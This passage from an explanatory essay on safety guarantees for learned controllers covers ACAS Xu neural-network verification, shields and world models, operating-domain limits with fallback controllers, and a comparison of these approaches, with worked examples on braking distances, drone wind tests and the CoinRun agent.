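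The researchers tested ten rules, each on between one and 45 networks. Six held in every network they were tested on, including one that the system must never advise "no turn" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in specified conditions. Another held in 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a rule that concerned a single network. Two rules failed. The researchers judged one failure acceptable, but the other exposed a real disagreement with the original table.

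These rules concern what the networks advise, not whether the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's movements together. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their method starts from every near-collision, where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to make the number of cases finite.

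Within about a minute, the method found near-collisions that also occurred without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a system that rounds its inputs, and only under restricted conditions. They proved it safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, out of an intended range of 100 to 1,200, but found another failure at 964. They also proved it safe when its own aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet a second and the other at exactly 185.

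Simulation would have missed much of this. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters, so more than nine in ten batches probably contained none.

ACAS-type tables can also provide a guarantee without any proof about the network's internal workings. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared a network with every entry of such a table and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table. The system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In simplified collision-avoidance systems, the networks got at least 97% of entries right, and the combination reproduced the full table exactly. The guarantee covers only the points on the table's grid, so values in between need separate treatment. The combination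 also reproduces any bad advice in the original table.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still calls neural-network verification an open problem. Even a successful proof may not fully apply to the program that runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. An input very close to a limit can therefore satisfy a rule in the proof but break it on a particular machine.

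### Shields and models of the world

Kwon and colleagues' shield discouraged actions that its model predicted would be harmful, but a shield can also block such actions outright. Blocking them can make even a badly trained policy safe if the model is right.

A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres a second, it needs 25 metres on a dry road where b = 8, and 50 metres on a wet road where b = 4. A shield built on the assumption that b is always at least 4 can block any action that would leave the car too little room to stop. Engineers can then prove that the car never hits a stationary obstacle it has detected in time, whatever its policy. On a dry road, the car keeps twice the distance it needs. On ice, where b might be 1, the assumption is false and the car needs 200 metres to stop, so it may crash even though the proof is valid.

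In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to much more capable systems. Their design combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They consider testing alone inadequate because testing relies on deployment resembling the test conditions. Deployment can itself make conditions differ from those tested, for instance if people drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them.

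The world model could range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to a model derived from the laws of physics. At the far end of their scale, there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. In the valve example, a verifier without a world model could prove that the agent never opens the valve at a reading of 90, but not that keeping it shut is safe.

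Small errors in the model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Critics object that a proof covers only what the model describes. They cite the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but the proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be imprecise and still be sound. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. The shield's assumption that b is at least 4 is likewise sound on both dry and wet roads. Dalrymple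 and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

Both replies are fair, and explicit assumptions are easier to check, but the proof can't show whether the model is sound in a new environment. Widening the model until it is certain to cover the real environment may leave few permitted actions, especially if it must allow for anything people might do. Learning the model from data brings back the original problem, because the learned model must also generalise. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish a learned model's safety, because errors elsewhere, such as in memory or planning, can still lead to unsafe decisions.

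The British research agency ARIA funds work on this agenda. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the agency has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Cybersecurity seems a sensible place to start, because a mathematical description can match a program much more closely than it can match a road. Ammann expects AI to make proofs far faster to produce, so that people will mostly need to check the specifications and assumptions. Faster proofs won't help them check assumptions about the physical world, such as how slippery a road is.

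### Staying within an operating domain

Developers can also avoid making claims about most new conditions by approving the agent only for an operating domain, a stated set of conditions such as dry roads in daylight. They hand control to a simpler system when the agent leaves that domain.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated delivery drone. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established method for finding hazards. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then ask how each control action could cause them if the system performs it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. A neural network has no separate components to examine, so *RL-STPA* instead divides the mission into phases and tests the agent in each one under disturbances.

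The drone was trained for 20 million steps to fly through a forest and land, then tested on how well it flew around a tree in 20 episodes at each of several wind speeds.

| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the agent was safe to deploy only in conditions close to its training conditions, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. For wider use, they added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet published the results.

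The tests don't establish that the drone is safe inside the limit. One failure in 20 episodes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as almost 22%. The drone also came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, even without wind. The researchers acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee, may miss rare failures and depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

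A domain limit protects people only if something enforces it. Suppose the drone fails on 1% of flights in acceptable wind and 45% in stronger wind, which it meets on 5% of flights. Its overall failure rate is then 3.2%. Now add a wind sensor that detects 90% of the dangerous flights and triggers an emergency landing, which itself fails 2% of the time. If there are no false alarms, the overall rate falls to

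0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 1.3%.

If the sensor also stops 3% of flights in acceptable wind, about two in five of its alarms are false. Operators may be tempted to make it less sensitive.

Wind is easy to measure, but the developers may not know which change to look for. A general detector raises an alarm when observations look unlike those from training, or when the networks in an ensemble disagree, as in the CoinRun experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a more rigorous version for prediction, in which a learner receives new inputs without the correct answers and must either produce a predictor with low error or reject the new data. No detector can catch a change that doesn't alter its observations, such as the mirrored camera image in Wibowo and colleagues' example.

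An alarm must also leave the simpler controller enough time to act. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which checks whether the agent's next action would leave the system in a state from which a cautious backup controller could still recover. If not, the backup takes over at once. The check needs to look only a few steps ahead, so it doesn't require a proof about the agent's whole policy. It still depends on a model that is accurate over those steps and a backup that works in conditions the agent couldn't handle. Braking to a stop is usually a safe backup for a car, but for an aircraft in a gale, an emergency landing may be as dangerous as flying on.

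### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What developers assume | What they can guarantee | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of the shift | The new distribution is within a known distance of the old one | Expected cost rises by at most that distance | Larger shifts, and very rare failures unless the distance is tiny |
| Robust reinforcement learning | The true dynamics lie in a chosen set | A minimum expected return for every model in the set | Dynamics outside the set, and changes to observations or rewards that it leaves out |
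| Verification and shielding | The network or world model matches the real system, and the specification includes every relevant harm | A property for all inputs in a range, or safety within the model | Effects missing from the model and harms missing from the specification |
| Operating domain and fallback | The system notices in time that it is leaving the domain, and the fallback works there | A limit on total risk, if each part has its own limit | Unnoticed changes, late alarms and failures of the fallback |

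Developers can combine these approaches. For instance, a shield can use a conservative set of models inside a restricted domain while a monitor checks whether the car brakes as the models predict. The combination still depends on the monitor detecting ice before the car needs to stop.

The CoinRun agent that runs to the right shows what each approach would require. If it fails on at most 3.3% of ordinary levels, and the coin moves in 10% of levels, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 13.3%. Robust training against different jump heights or levels of friction wouldn't teach it to seek the coin. The agent could pass a verifier that checks only whether it avoids lava, and a detector of unusual images might not flag a familiar coin in a new place. These three methods work only if someone has realised that the coin's position matters, and calculating the 13.3% limit requires knowing what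 share of levels has changed.
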